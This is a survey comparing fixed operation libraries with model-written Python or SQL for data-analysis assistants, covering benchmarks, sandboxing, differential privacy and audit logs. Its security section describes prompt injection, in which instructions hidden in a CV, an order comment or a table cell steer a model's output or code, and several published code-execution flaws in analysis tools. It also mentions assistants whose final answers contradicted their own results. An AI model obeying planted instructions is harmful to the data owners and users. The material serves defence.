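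The test favours Python in two ways. First, the researchers established the right answers by having five commercial models write Python for every question. They kept a question only if at least four programs produced an answer and all the answers agreed. This removed nearly half of the hard questions, probably including many on which code tends to go wrong. Second, only the Python version's prompt included five rows of the table.

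Luo, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *GeoJSON Agents*, ran a similar comparison on 70 mapping tasks, using GPT-4o. One system could call any of 40 functions, for example to draw a 500-metre zone around every bus stop, while the other wrote Python. In both systems, a planner divided the task into steps and a worker carried them out. A task counted as solved if the system completed it in at least one of five attempts.

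| Tasks | Number | Function calls | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 40 | 92.5% | 97.5% |
| Intermediate | 20 | 85% | 100% |
| Advanced | 10 | 60% | 90% |
| All | 70 | 85.71% | 97.14% |

The 30-point gap on advanced tasks is a difference of only three tasks. But code also solved more tasks in six other configurations, by one to twelve out of 70. The full set of tasks cost about $12 with code and $28 with function calls, because the function-calling prompts kept repeating the documentation for all 40 functions.

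The code version again had an advantage unrelated to the range of operations it could use. Its worker could revise a failing program up to five times before reporting back, while the other worker could make only one function call per step and had to wait for the planner to order a retry.

### Where the tool users went wrong

Missing operations explain only a small part of the gap in *InData*. The model that wrote its questions was told to write only ones that the 100 tools could answer. As a check, two models tried to answer every question with the tools after seeing a correct Python solution. At least one succeeded on 85.1% of the hard questions, so the tools were sufficient for at least that share, and probably more.

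The length of the tool list mattered little for the best model. On the hard questions with a known tool solution, gpt-oss-120b scored 79.4% with all 100 tools and 79.2% with only the tools that the solution used. Long tool lists hurt small models more. On easy questions, one model with a billion parameters improved from 11.1% to 42.8% when it had only the tools it needed.

Giving gpt-oss-120b the correct Python program and five rows of data raised its accuracy on hard questions only from 69.6% to 74.9%. The model still failed a quarter of the time when it only had to translate a finished program into tool calls, so working out a method was not the main difficulty.

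The records of how the runs ended give a better explanation. Here are the four best models on the hard questions:

| Model | Right with Python | Right with tools | Wrong with tools | No answer with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 94% | 70% | 6% | 24% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 85% | 68% | 18% | 14% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 90% | 60% | 12% | 28% |
| Qwen3-30B | 82% | 51% | 20% | 29% |

The last two columns are estimates because they assume that every correct answer came through the reporting tool. A run that stopped early could also score if its last tool result happened to be correct.

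With tools, gpt-oss-120b gave a wrong answer to about 6% of the questions, and with Python it also failed on 6%. Almost the entire gap between the two scores comes from questions it never finished with tools, because it ran out of turns (15%) or gave up (9%). A higher turn limit would probably have let it answer some of these correctly, though they may have been the hardest questions. For a user who would rather have no answer than a wrong one, the tools did much better than the overall scores suggest.

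A long chain of tool calls is more likely to fail because an error in any one call can ruin the analysis. A hard question took gpt-oss-120b about 17 turns, including roughly 16 tool calls. If each of 16 calls has a 2% chance of ruining the analysis, only about 72% of analyses succeed (0.98<sup>16</sup> ≈ 0.72). A program may need the same 16 steps, but the model writes them together, and Python passes each intermediate table to the next step, so the model does not have to copy file names.

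Accuracy with tools fell from 69.6% to 61.0% when the researchers changed only how the questions spelled column names, for example from `patient_age` to "patient age". The model could have looked up the real names with one or two extra calls. The researchers didn't test Python on the altered questions, so its accuracy might have fallen too.

Luo and colleagues examined each failure. The function-calling system failed ten tasks. In five of them, the worker called the wrong function even though the library contained everything it needed. For example, when the task was to map population density, it called a function that finds the main direction of a polygon.

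The other five produced incomplete or incorrect results. One task was to score how accessible fast food was in each region. The worker counted the restaurants and stopped, because the planner hadn't specified how to turn the counts into a score. The failure was in choosing a method, so a better counting function wouldn't have prevented it.

The code system failed only two tasks, but both programs ran without an error. One produced a map of building density with every value blank, and someone had to look at the result to notice.

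Planning affected accuracy more than the choice of interface did. Removing the planner lowered accuracy by 40 points with function calls and by 39 points with code, while the gap between the two interfaces was only 11 points.

### The same functions, called from a program

In both of these tests, Python gave the model more operations to choose from and also let it write several steps together. Two studies from 2026 separate these effects by keeping the functions the same and changing only how the model calls them.

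*HyperTool* (Du, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses much the same arrangement as Anthropic's engineering post. The model writes a short program that calls existing tools, and then reads only what the program returns. If the model needs to judge a result before deciding what to do next, it ends the program at that point.

They fine-tuned two Qwen3 models to write such programs, and compared them with fine-tuned versions that called tools one at a time:

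| Model | One call at a time | Calls inside a program |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 20.9% | 33.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.2% | 35.3% |

The tasks covered financial analysis, code repositories, navigation and web search. Financial analysis, the area closest to working with tables, improved the most, from 32.5% to 62.5% for the smaller model and from 40% to 62.5% for the larger one. Web search improved by only 2 and 6 points for the two models, probably because a model usually has to read one search result before it can choose the next search.

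This is good evidence that calling operations one at a time lowers scores, at least for these older open models. The training examples were designed for the new format, so they may account for part of the gain. But even without extra training, the models scored about 10 points higher when they wrote Python in the style of CodeAct than when they made ordinary calls.

Operation-R1's lead over the step-by-step Chain-of-Table also fits this explanation, though Operation-R1 had special training too.

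In *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (2026), Patel, Sen and colleagues at the consulting firm PwC tested 14 newer models, released between November 2024 and July 2026. Each model received 309 requests and had to call the right functions with the right arguments. In one version of the test it made ordinary tool calls in JSON, and in the other it wrote a Python script that called functions from the same list.

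The scripts did as well as JSON or better for 11 of the 14 models:

| Model | JSON calls | Calls in a Python script |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.8% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84.5% | 86.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 76.1% | 80.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 72.2% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 73.5% | 84.1% |
| Average of all 14 models | 78.6% | 77.0% |

The average is higher for JSON because three OpenAI models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4-mini, did 20 to 27 points worse with scripts. These models wrote a backslash followed by the letter n where a new line should have started, so any script longer than one line failed. The other 11 models averaged 82.3% with scripts and 78.0% with JSON.

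A smaller test used 52 tasks with chains of 2 to 20 calls, in which each step depends on the one before. Scripts did better for six models, worse for seven and equally well for one, although they should have had a clear lead if calling functions one at a time causes the loss. With scripts, Claude Sonnet 5 improved from 80.8% to 96.2%, while GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 96.2% to 90.4%. According to the paper's text, all five Anthropic models did at least as well with scripts in every test, but in its table Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 88.5% to 73.1% on these chains.

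Patel and colleagues report an 18.8-point lead for scripts on chains of 12 or more calls, where the explanation predicts the largest effect. However, only ten of the tasks had 13 or more calls.

The test also leaves out the main advantage of a script, which is carrying real results from one step to the next. The test's functions were stubs, which do no work and just return their inputs. One task asks for the circumference of a circle with radius 7, and then for the perimeter of a square whose sides equal that circumference. A real function would return about 44, and the script would pass this number to the next function. The stub returned 7, so the model had to work out the circumference itself. The results therefore show only whether a model can name the right functions and inputs.

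The study also let models request many independent calls in one turn, which *InData* didn't allow. Claude Sonnet 5 did this perfectly for up to 70 ordinary calls, but never produced the complete set when 100 were needed. With a script, it handled all 100. GPT-5.6 Sol managed 100 calls either way, so not every model has this limit. Few questions about a sales table need 100 separate calls, but checking every column of a wide table for errors might.

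### Small languages and whole programs

If calling operations one at a time is the main problem, a model should do well with a small set of operations when it can write the whole analysis at once. Al Mazrouei (2025), in *Anka*, designed a language that offers a way to test this. It has 18 data operations, each with only one correct form, and every step must give its result a name. This program adds up the shop's orders above 100:

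```
STEP keep_big:
    FILTER orders WHERE amount > 100 INTO big_orders
STEP add_up:
    AGGREGATE big_orders COMPUTE SUM(amount) AS total INTO answer
```

The answer is 950, from orders 2, 3 and 5. Unlike a tool-calling assistant, the model writes both steps before anything runs. The language was not in any model's training data, so the prompt included a guide of about 100 lines.

Claude 3.5 Haiku scored as follows:

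| Type of task | Number of tasks | Anka | Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several steps | 10 | 100% | 60% |
| Finance | 20 | 90% | 85% |
| Filtering | 10 | 96.7% | 100% |
| Complex logic | 10 | 90% | 100% |
| Calculated columns, grouping and text | 30 | 100% | 100% |
| Overall, as reported | | 95.8% | 91.2% |

The most common mistake in the failed Python programs was reusing a name. Suppose the manager asks what share of the order value has been paid. The orders are worth 1,100 in total and the paid ones 600, so the answer is 54.5%. But if the program overwrites `orders` with only the paid orders, it divides 600 by 600 and reports 100%. Anka's rule that each step must name its result makes this mistake less likely.

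The evidence for Anka is thin. Its 40-point lead comes from ten tasks. The benchmark also included 20 tasks designed to trigger common errors, but the results table leaves them out, and the overall scores match the average of the other 80. Ten tasks that each pass or fail can't produce a score of 96.7%, so the scoring must have differed from the description.

The models were also small and are now old. The second one, GPT-4o-mini, scored 86.7% with Anka and 60% with Python on the multi-step tasks. Newer models make fewer of these mistakes. The small open model gpt-oss-20b wrote correct Python for 90% of the hard questions in *InData*, each designed to need at least ten operations. Anka does show that a model can learn a small data language from a short guide. No one has tested whether such a language still improves accuracy for the best models.

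PyDough's perfect score on dbt's insurance questions is a more recent success for the same general approach.

Models have done much worse in other specialised languages. *DSL-Bench* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 18 languages, for purposes ranging from querying databases to designing circuits and programming quantum computers. On average, 31.37% of the programs were valid but only 11.64% did what the task required, so about 63% of the valid programs were wrong. The choice of language accounted for 77% of the variation in correctness, and the choice of model for only 8%.

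Part of the contrast with Anka comes from the prompts, because Zhou and colleagues gave the models no guide to the language in their main test. But adding instructions and examples raised the share of correct programs by only 2.42 percentage points on average, and reduced it for six of the 18 languages.

A more important difference is probably how much specialist knowledge each language requires. Anka's operations closely resemble those of SQL and pandas, so a model only needs to learn a new notation. Some of the other languages require knowledge of analogue circuits or advanced mathematics. Scores tended to be lower for languages that required more specialist knowledge, although 18 languages are too few to establish this firmly.

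Familiar notation can also lead a model to make errors. When writing one language, models kept using fragments of an older version, which they had presumably seen more often in training. A company that designs its own query language should therefore be careful about changing the meaning of SQL commands that models have already learned.

Giving the model better support made a larger difference, raising correctness by an average of 16.29 points on five of the languages. The model looked up documentation, wrote a program and then corrected it using feedback from the software that checked it. An assistant answering a new question could also use documentation and error messages, but it would have no known correct result to check its program against.

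The benchmark left out the leading closed models. Its largest models were DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-4.7, so current frontier models may do considerably better.

### Tested functions and finished programs

A system can also combine tested operations with generated code. *Reliable Data Science Analysis with Large Language Models via Multi-Agent Tools Orchestration* (Zou, You and colleagues, 2026) compares writing a whole program to answering an essay question. Its system, MATO, is meant to turn that task into multiple-choice and fill-in-the-blank questions.

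MATO has a library of 223 tested functions, which a language model helped to write. It handles a question in these stages:

1. The model cleans the table, for example by dealing with missing values.
2. It divides the question into smaller tasks.
3. For each task, it chooses a function and reads the function's source code.
4. It writes the Python that calls the function, and a sandbox runs it.
5. If something fails, another call to the model tries to repair it.

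Reading the source code can reveal details that a short description omits, such as whether an average skips blanks. If no function is similar enough to the task, the model writes its own code.

The team compared MATO with InfiAgent, which relies on a single model with a prompt, and MetaGPT, which divides the work among several model-based agents:

| Model | InfiAgent | MetaGPT | MATO |
|---|---|---|---|
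| GPT-4.1 | 92.1% | 95.3% | 98.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 89.4% | 94.5% | 96.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.4% | 92.9% | 95.7% |
| GPT-4o | 81.5% | 94.1% | 94.9% |
| Qwen-Max | 50.8% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

MATO came first with every model, and the weakest model gained the most. With GPT-4o, its lead over MetaGPT was less than one point. The library's contribution is unclear because MATO also adds data cleaning, planning and repair, and the published abstract doesn't include results without the functions. The team also corrected the benchmark's questions before using them. Still, the results suggest that a model can benefit from tested functions without losing the ability to write code.

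Bray and colleagues go further and have people write the whole program. Their experiment used invented manufacturing data and 11 analytical tasks, such as counting records, ranking sites with ties and finding sites with no deviations. Three open models, each with about 8 billion parameters, had to explore the database and write a suitable SQL query, using their tools at most eight times. In the competing system, Qwen3-8B interpreted the question, and fixed rules then selected an approved program.

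Each system attempted every task five times from an ordinary question, and five more times from an exact statement of what the question meant:

| Starting point | Models writing SQL | Approved programs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question | 0 of 165 | 55 of 55 |
| Exact statement of the meaning | 0 of 165 | 55 of 55 |
| Total | 0 of 330 | 110 of 110 |

A program counted as correct only if it returned the right meaning, value and supporting records, with the correct role for each record, on the original data and on four altered copies. The copies tested cases such as duplicates, ties, blanks and empty groups.

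A query that works today can easily fail such a test. Suppose the manager asks how many refunds each region had:

```sql
SELECT region, COUNT(*) FROM orders WHERE status = 'refunded' GROUP BY region
```

This returns 1 for North but no row for South, where the correct answer is 0. If nobody had asked for a refund, the result would be empty. One of the models made a similar mistake in all five attempts at the simplest counting task. It found the correct 17 records but gave them the wrong role, and its query returned nothing when there were no records to count.

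However, strict scoring explains little of the overall result, because even on the original data, only those five runs produced the right number. Of the 330 runs, 55 returned a final program, 220 ended in rejection, and 55 used up their eight tool calls.

This is surprisingly poor, since a compressed version of Qwen3-8B wrote correct Python for 81.7% of the hard questions in *InData*. The two tests differ in many ways, but the gap suggests that the set-up caused much of the failure. Bray and colleagues acknowledge that a larger model, a bigger budget or a different way of calling tools could give better results.

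The fixed-operation system got its perfect score on 11 tasks for which engineers had already written and tested programs. Half of its runs didn't involve a model, so they only confirmed that the programs worked. In the other half, the model had to recognise which supported request the user was making, and it did so correctly all 55 times.

The experiment supports using a tested program when one already exists, instead of asking a small model to write a new one. It provides little evidence about whether fixed operations are more accurate than code. If the engineers had written their 11 programs in Python and tested them just as carefully, those programs would presumably have scored 110 out of 110 too.

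## Security and privacy when the model acts on data

A Python program can be as accurate as a list of approved operations, but running Python that a model has just written adds a security risk. The program can do anything the account running it is allowed to do. Suppose the shop's assistant runs on a server that also holds customers' addresses and a settings file with the database password. A question about average sales needs only `orders.csv`, but Python doesn't stop the program from opening the other files, logging in to the database or sending what it finds to another computer.

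Even without an attacker, generated code can corrupt data or leak it by calling an outside service. *InData* bases its case for read-only tools partly on accidents like these.

### Instructions hidden in a question or a cell

Anyone who can influence what a model reads can influence the code it writes. In a prompt injection attack, somebody plants instructions in the text the model reads. The attacker can put them in the data or, if strangers can use the assistant, in a question.

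*Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) gives the example of an employer who asks a model to summarise an applicant's strengths and weaknesses. The applicant can include a sentence in their CV that steers the model towards a favourable summary, and can hide it from the employer by using white text on a white page. A customer of the shop could similarly steer the model with a sentence in the comments box of an order.

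The attack works because the request and the data both reach the model as text, and the model has to work out which parts are instructions. LlamaIndex, a toolkit for connecting models to data, has an engine that turns questions into pandas code. By default, it puts the first five rows of the table into the prompt, so a comment in one of those rows reaches the model before it writes the program. LlamaIndex's documentation page, *Pandas*, warns that "arbitrary code execution is possible on the machine running this tool". It advises against using the engine in production and says that doing so would require heavy sandboxing or virtual machines (simulated computers isolated from the real one).

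### Published flaws in data-analysis tools

Several similar tools have run model-written code without isolating it properly, so an attacker who could steer the model could run code on the server.

Two such flaws in Vanna.AI, a library for asking questions of a database, became public in June 2024. GitLab's *CVE-2024-5826* (2024) attributes one to the lack of a sandbox, rates its severity 9.8 out of 10 and lists no fix. The other, described in NVD's *CVE-2024-5565*, was in the charting feature, which was on by default. Vanna answered questions with SQL but drew its charts with Python written by the model. A product that seems to use only a restricted language may therefore also run free-form code. According to The Hacker News' *Prompt Injection Flaw* (2024), Vanna responded to the charting flaw with a guide to using the library more safely.

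PandasAI, which also answers questions about data with generated Python code, tried to make that code safe by blocking certain imports and using allow-lists. Researchers at NVIDIA got past these restrictions, according to CERT Coordination Center's *PandasAI interactive prompt function can be exploited to run arbitrary Python code* (2025). The developer, SinaptikAI, added a choice of security settings and released a sandbox.

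The flaw appeared again in 2026 in Langflow and Flowise, two tools for building assistants from ready-made parts. Both offer a part that answers questions about CSV files, and Langflow's permanently enabled the option to allow dangerous code, according to GitLab's *CVE-2026-27966* (2026).

An attacker could exploit a flaw in Flowise without logging in. Flowise has since issued an update. Zero Day Initiative's *FlowiseAI Flowise CSV Agent Prompt Injection Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026) attributes the flaw to Flowise putting untrusted text into the prompt without cleaning it enough, while GitLab's *CVE-2026-41264* (2026) attributes it to the lack of proper sandboxing. Fixing the sandbox seems more important because it limits the damage even when a harmful instruction gets through.

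### What a sandbox limits

A sandbox usually combines several restrictions:

| Restriction | What it is meant to stop | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation from the server | Reading passwords and unrelated files | Flaws in the sandbox, and misuse of any file placed inside it |
| No network access | Code sending data elsewhere | Data in the output, which the assistant passes on |
| Read-only data | Deleting or changing records | Reading every record supplied |
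| Limits on time and memory | One program tying up the server | Many small requests, each within the limits |

Data can leave the organisation even when the sandbox has no internet access. Pawlak and colleagues point out that the output returned to the model routinely includes parts of the data. If another company hosts the model, that company receives those parts too. If the assistant can also send email, the model could copy them into a message.

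The safest course is to put as little data as possible into the sandbox. To calculate the average sale by region, the program needs the region, status and amount of each order, but not the customers' names or comments.

### What an allow-list removes

An allow-list prevents harmful actions by giving the model no way to express them. No combination of `filter`, `group_by` and `aggregate` can open the password file, even if a hidden comment contains an instruction to do so. A fixed library protects against actions like this better than a sandbox does, if the library's operations treat their inputs only as data.

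Langroid, a framework for building assistants, shows why this condition matters. Its table tool, `pandas_eval`, evaluated pandas expressions. The model was given it as a single operation, but its input was a small program. After an earlier flaw, Langroid added a filter to block dangerous expressions. Wiz's *CVE-2026-25481* describes how that filter also failed, which Langroid fixed in version 0.59.32. An `aggregate` operation that accepts only "sum", "mean" or "count" is much easier to secure than one that accepts any formula.

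A model can also use a safe operation for the wrong purpose. An attacker might use a hidden comment to make it leave out the southern orders, which takes only an ordinary `filter`. A sandbox wouldn't stop this either, because the program does nothing dangerous. If the library includes an operation for emailing reports, an attacker may try to make the model send one to the wrong person. The software can reduce that risk by limiting the recipients or asking the user to confirm each one.

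Fixed operations need resource limits as well. A `join` that matches every row of one 100,000-row table with every row of another produces 10 billion rows.

*Data Agents Under Attack* (2026) tested six data assistants, four open-source and two commercial, and none blocked the full range of attacks. The commercial ones resisted many attempts to take control of them but were still vulnerable to misleading evidence and to requests that waste resources. Replacing the underlying model changed which attacks worked but didn't remove the risk, so a company can't rely on a better model alone. It can run a fixed library inside a sandbox to get the protection of both.

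### Ten salaries

Even together, these defences don't guarantee privacy, because correct answers to permitted questions can reveal a secret. Suppose an assistant may report average salaries but never an individual one. It reports that ten employees earn 50,000 on average, and that nine of them earn 48,000 on average. The ten salaries add up to 500,000 and the nine to 432,000, so the tenth employee earns 68,000.

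In general, if *n* people average *a* and the average without one person is *b*, that person earns

*na* − (*n* − 1)*b*

Comparing two averages can reveal one person's salary. The calculation needs only `filter` and `aggregate`, and neither changes any data. The second query may look harmless because, as OpenDP's *Differencing Attack* notes, ordinary conditions can happen to exclude exactly one person. A manager who asks for the average salary of all staff, and then of staff hired before March, might learn a new colleague's pay without meaning to.

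Refusing questions about small groups wouldn't help here, because the groups have ten and nine members. In *The Tracker* (1979), Denning, Denning and Schwartz showed that such limits almost never protect a database. Their example has 12 employees of a college, including Dodd, the only female professor of computer science. The system answers questions only about groups of 2 to 10 people. The upper limit is there because subtracting a group of 11 from the total would reveal the twelfth person. But the system will still report that the five women earn $90,000 in total and that the four who aren't computer science professors earn $75,000. The difference, $15,000, is Dodd's salary.

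They also found a method that works for any group too small to ask about directly. Call that group *C*, and let *T* be a group of middling size, such as the men. If *S* stands for total salary, then

*S*(*C*) = *S*(*C* or *T*) + *S*(*C* or not *T*) − *S*(everyone)

The first two terms count the members of *C* twice and everyone else once, so subtracting the total for everyone leaves the total for *C*. In Dodd's case, the men plus Dodd earn $119,000 and the women, including Dodd, earn $90,000. Subtracting the $194,000 that everyone earns together again gives $15,000. The system will not give the total for everyone, but the questioner can get it by adding the totals for men and women.

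If the smallest permitted group has *k* people out of *n*, *T* can be any group with between 2*k* and *n* − 2*k* members. Denning and colleagues concluded that severe limits on group size would make a database useless for statistics and would still not keep its records secret.

*SAFENLIDB* (2025) applies the same concern to language-model assistants for databases. A user can combine the answers to several permitted questions and hide the important questions among many harmless ones, so checking each question separately isn't enough. *Data Agents Under Attack* recommends controlling how much a user learns over a whole session, though two colleagues could still ask one question each and compare the answers.

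### Less exact answers

The other usual remedy is to give approximate answers. If the assistant rounds average salaries to the nearest 5,000, both averages become 50,000. The missing salary could then be anything from about 2,500 to 97,500.

Differential privacy adds random noise to guarantee that adding or removing one person's record changes the probability of any particular result by a factor of at most *e*<sup>*ε*</sup>. A smaller *ε* (epsilon) means more privacy and more noise. At *ε* = 1, a common rule of thumb, the factor is about 2.7.

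OpenDP, which makes differential privacy software, demonstrates it on the incomes of about 1,000 Californians. An attacker who knows the average income of the whole group asks for the total without one person. The software caps each income at $200,000 and adds noise. This gives an average of $31,825 for the others, which is close enough to the true average of $34,414 for some purposes. But when the attacker uses subtraction to work out the missing person's income, the result is about $2.6 million, when the true figure is zero.

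Noise distorts the averages of small groups more than those of large ones. A standard method adds noise to the total, with an average size equal to the cap divided by *ε*. With a cap of 200,000 and *ε* = 1, the noise typically shifts the average of 1,000 people by about 200. It shifts the average of ten people by about 20,000, which would make the average of our ten salaries nearly useless.

Someone who could repeat a question indefinitely could average out the noise. The system therefore has a privacy budget, a total allowance of *ε*, and each answer uses up part of it.

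Model-written SQL complicates differential privacy, because two queries with the same meaning may need different amounts of noise. *PIMENTO* (2026) looks for the version that needs less. The choice depends on the private data, so comparing the versions uses some of the privacy budget. Buyers also need to check what a product guarantees. NIST, the American standards agency, published guidelines in 2025 for evaluating vendors' claims about differential privacy.

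### DataSHIELD and OpenSAFELY

Health researchers faced the choice between fixed operations and general code long before language models. They need to analyse detailed records about individuals but usually shouldn't see them. DataSHIELD, begun in 2009, lets researchers use only permitted commands. OpenSAFELY, which analyses patient records from family doctors in England, accepts general code and checks the results. In both, the analysis runs where the records are kept.

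| | DataSHIELD | OpenSAFELY |
|---|---|---|
| What researchers write | Permitted commands | A query in a restricted language, then Python, R or Stata |
| What they develop it on | The real records, without seeing them | Dummy data |
| What checks the results | Software, immediately | At least two people, usually within a week |
| Who can see what they did | The organisation holding the data | The public |

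*DataSHIELD* (Avraam, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) describes server software that first checks that a command is on the list and that its inputs are in a permitted form. The command then either saves a new table on the server or returns a summary. No command prints the records. Regression commands also leave out the residuals, the differences between people's actual and predicted values, because these could reveal individual data. By default, the software does not return a table of counts if any cell represents only one or two people.

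These limits wouldn't prevent the salary calculation, since nine people are more than enough to meet them. The data holder can choose a stricter mode, called "avocado", which blocks commands that could be used to compare groups differing by one person. According to dsTidyverse, an add-on that gives DataSHIELD its own versions of `filter` and `group_by`, avocado mode blocks both. The default mode, "banana", allows them. Blocking the attack this way therefore also removes two of the most useful operations in everyday analysis.

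In the default mode, protection depends partly on written agreements and on a permanent log of every command. If a single command reveals someone's data, the log won't help because the command looks like normal work, so the developers have to correct the command itself. An attack that takes several steps may leave a recognisable pattern, and Avraam and colleagues say that the DataSHIELD community is working on software to block such attempts as they happen. *Federated Time‐to‐Event Data Analysis Using Piecewise Exponential Regression in DataSHIELD* acknowledges that a malicious analyst might be able to reconstruct some individual data, but states that no such attack on DataSHIELD is known.

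Researchers who use DataSHIELD also have fewer methods to choose from, because somebody has to write a safe version of each one. Its users have extended the range with more than 20 packages. *dsSynthetic* explains that an analysis is harder to write and debug when you can't see the data. The dsSynthetic package generates artificial records that are statistically similar to the real data, for researchers to practise on.

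In OpenSAFELY, a researcher writes the analysis on an ordinary computer, using dummy data with the same structure as the real records. Once the code runs to completion, the system runs it on the real records in a container, a form of isolated environment. The researcher can view the resulting tables and charts in a secure area, but can't take them out until at least two trained checkers have approved them.

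Most checks take less than half an hour, according to the Bennett Institute's *Output checking helps to keep private data safe* (2025), but a request can wait several days. That wait is reasonable for a medical study but much too long for a manager who wants the average sale by region.

An AI assistant could use the same arrangement to write and correct its code on dummy data, without seeing a real record. However, dummy data may lack the oddities of the real data. If all the dummy amounts are plain numbers, the program may still fail on a real entry such as "300 USD".

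Researchers using OpenSAFELY also cannot keep their methods secret. The platform logs every run in public and publishes the code with the results or, if the project is unfinished, at most 12 months after the code first runs on real records. This is safe because the researchers write the code without access to patients' data.

They lose some precision too. OpenSAFELY's *Updated disclosure control guidance* tells researchers to remove counts of 7 or less and then round the rest. The threshold used to be 5. When researchers then rounded to the nearest 5, readers could tell that a published count of 5 was really 6 or 7, because any smaller count would have been removed. Under the new rule, the smallest published count is 10, which could mean anything from 8 to 12.

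At first, OpenSAFELY recommended rounding only when the checkers saw a risk that someone could combine results. As more projects studied overlapping groups of patients, the checkers found it harder to judge which results could be combined. OpenSAFELY now recommends rounding every count.

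## What a reviewer can check in an operation log and in code

OpenSAFELY's checkers look for results that could identify a patient, but a reviewer checking whether an analysis is correct needs to see how the assistant got from the table to the answer.

### What an audit requires

An auditor must be able to tell which records the assistant used, what it did to them, in what order, and how it interpreted terms such as "sale".

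The same operations can give different results in a different sequence, which is easy to overlook. Suppose the manager wants to leave out small amounts. If the assistant keeps the paid orders above 100 and then averages them by region, the result is 300 for the North and 150 for the South. If it averages the paid orders by region first and then keeps the averages above 100, the result is 200 for the North and nothing for the South.

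Kolli, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Enterprise Analytics Agents*, tested an assistant at Thumbtack, an online marketplace. For each run they recorded the question, the configuration, every tool call and query, the outputs, any errors and retries, and the final answer. An operation log alone would omit the final answer, because the model writes it after the last operation. That answer can contradict the assistant's own query results, as 11 of 150 answers did with the stronger of two model configurations.

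### The six orders under review

Suppose the assistant reports an average sale of 300 for North and 100 for South. The operation log reads:

```
1. group_by   column: region
2. aggregate  column: amount   function: mean
```

The equivalent Python is one line:

```python
result = orders.groupby("region")["amount"].mean()
```

Neither the operation log nor the code contains a step that removes refunds. A manager who knows that refunds don't count as sales can see the omission in either one, but a reviewer who doesn't know this would miss it, because every recorded step is correct.

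Neither version shows what happened to order 6, which has no amount, because this log leaves out the `blanks: ignore` setting. The reviewer would have to look up the defaults. A library can reject any request that omits the setting, but Python runs without it.

Rows with no region are also easy to lose, because the pandas `groupby` drops them by default. If order 5 lost its region, South's average would fall to 50 and the order's 150 would not appear in the result. SQL would put the order in a separate group for blank regions.

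Sometimes a reader can see which operation the code uses but doesn't know what that operation does. *MUSE* (Chen, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes a sales forecast in which `dropna()` deletes every row with a missing value. This removes the early part of each product's history, including rows that could still be useful. A participant in another experiment asked what `fillna()` did and learned that it replaced missing values with the word "Unknown".

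Row counts expose many of these problems without requiring the reviewer to understand the code. Here is what they would look like if the assistant filtered the orders correctly but then joined them to the table in which North has two managers:

| Step | Rows before | Rows after | Blank amounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep paid orders | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Add the managers | 5 | 7 | 1 |
| Average by region | 7 | 2 | 1, skipped |

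Row counts can reveal a mistake, because adding a manager's name shouldn't create two more orders. Free-form code can report these counts too. *WaitGPT* (2024) describes a tool that draws a model's Python program as a diagram of operations and inserts commands into the program to report the number of rows and columns as the data changes. The counts help less when a filter is missing, though a manager who sees that the average includes all six orders might remember the refund.

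### Eight kinds of error

*GROUND* divides errors in business analysis into eight kinds. The examples below come from the shop, and the last column gives the most a fixed library could do about each one.

| Kind of error | Example | Effect of a fixed library |
|---|---|---|
| Schema: a table or column that doesn't exist | Averaging a `profit` column | Prevents it by checking names |
| Cost: a needlessly expensive query | Reading ten years of orders to report on one week | Prevents it if operations have limits |
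| Security: data the user may not see | Showing northern orders to the southern manager | Prevents it if software removes those rows first |
| Join: the wrong link between tables | Matching managers to orders by surname | Prevents it if only approved joins exist |
| Grain: counting at the wrong level | Counting northern orders twice | Prevents it if the library knows what each row represents |
| Filter: a missing condition | Including refunds | Makes it visible |
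| Metric: the wrong formula | Dividing sales by customers instead of orders | Makes it visible |
| Explanation: an unsupported cause | Blaming low southern sales on staffing | None |

A bare set of operations such as `filter` and `join` reliably prevents only references to columns that don't exist, and Python also stops with an error on such a reference. The other protections need declared joins, access rules and so on. A semantic layer can also prevent many filter and metric errors.

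The experiment in *GROUND* shows how often most of these errors occur. It used 100 questions about invented car dealerships. Eighty-two needed a query, and the other 18 called for a refusal or a request for clarification. Four systems answered them, all using Claude Opus 4.8:

- The first gave the model only the structure of the tables.
- The second searched for relevant table and column descriptions and gave it those.
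- The third gave it approved definitions of the business measures.
- GROUND itself added the approved joins and each user's access rule, checked every query, and returned any violations to the model for up to three revisions.

| Result | Table structure | Retrieved descriptions | Definitions | GROUND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct values | 0% | 0% | 50.0% | 95.1% |
| Schema errors | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
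| Metric errors | 1% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Join errors | 12% | 7% | 5% | 0% |
| Grain errors | 15% | 15% | 0% | 0% |
| Filter errors | 78% | 53% | 0% | 0% |
| Security errors | 78% | 53% | 35% | 0% |

There were no schema errors, so a strong model rarely makes the mistake that a fixed library prevents most reliably. Filter errors were far more common, but the first two systems did not have the definitions they needed, such as that "service revenue" covered only closed retail orders at active dealers. Once the model had the definitions, the filter errors disappeared, even though no software was checking for them.

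The paper argues that access rules must be enforced, because the system with definitions still showed users data they weren't allowed to see. But that system had never received the access rules. GROUND had them, and only 9 of its 82 queries needed revision, so telling the model the rules may account for much of the improvement. Enforcement is still worth having for the remaining cases, particularly when a violation would expose someone's data.

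The scoring also favoured GROUND because it used the same checks that had corrected GROUND's queries. A second test used real American vehicle-safety complaints and answers written by hand. GROUND got every value right in the first run and about 97% in three later runs, compared with 68% for the system that had only definitions. Neither test has a reported result for explanation errors.

A query can pass these checks and still be wrong. On a harder set of questions, Llama-3.3-70B broke no filter or access rules under GROUND, but only 25% of its results were correct. In all three runs, Claude Opus 4.8 invented a formula for year-over-year change, a measure that had not been defined.

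### The right number from the wrong method

One question put to the assistant at Thumbtack was how first-quarter revenue compared with the year before. In one run, its revenue figures were within about 0.3% of the expected ones. But it had used a different table from the one the finance experts prescribed, and it hadn't split revenue into the number of projects and revenue per project.

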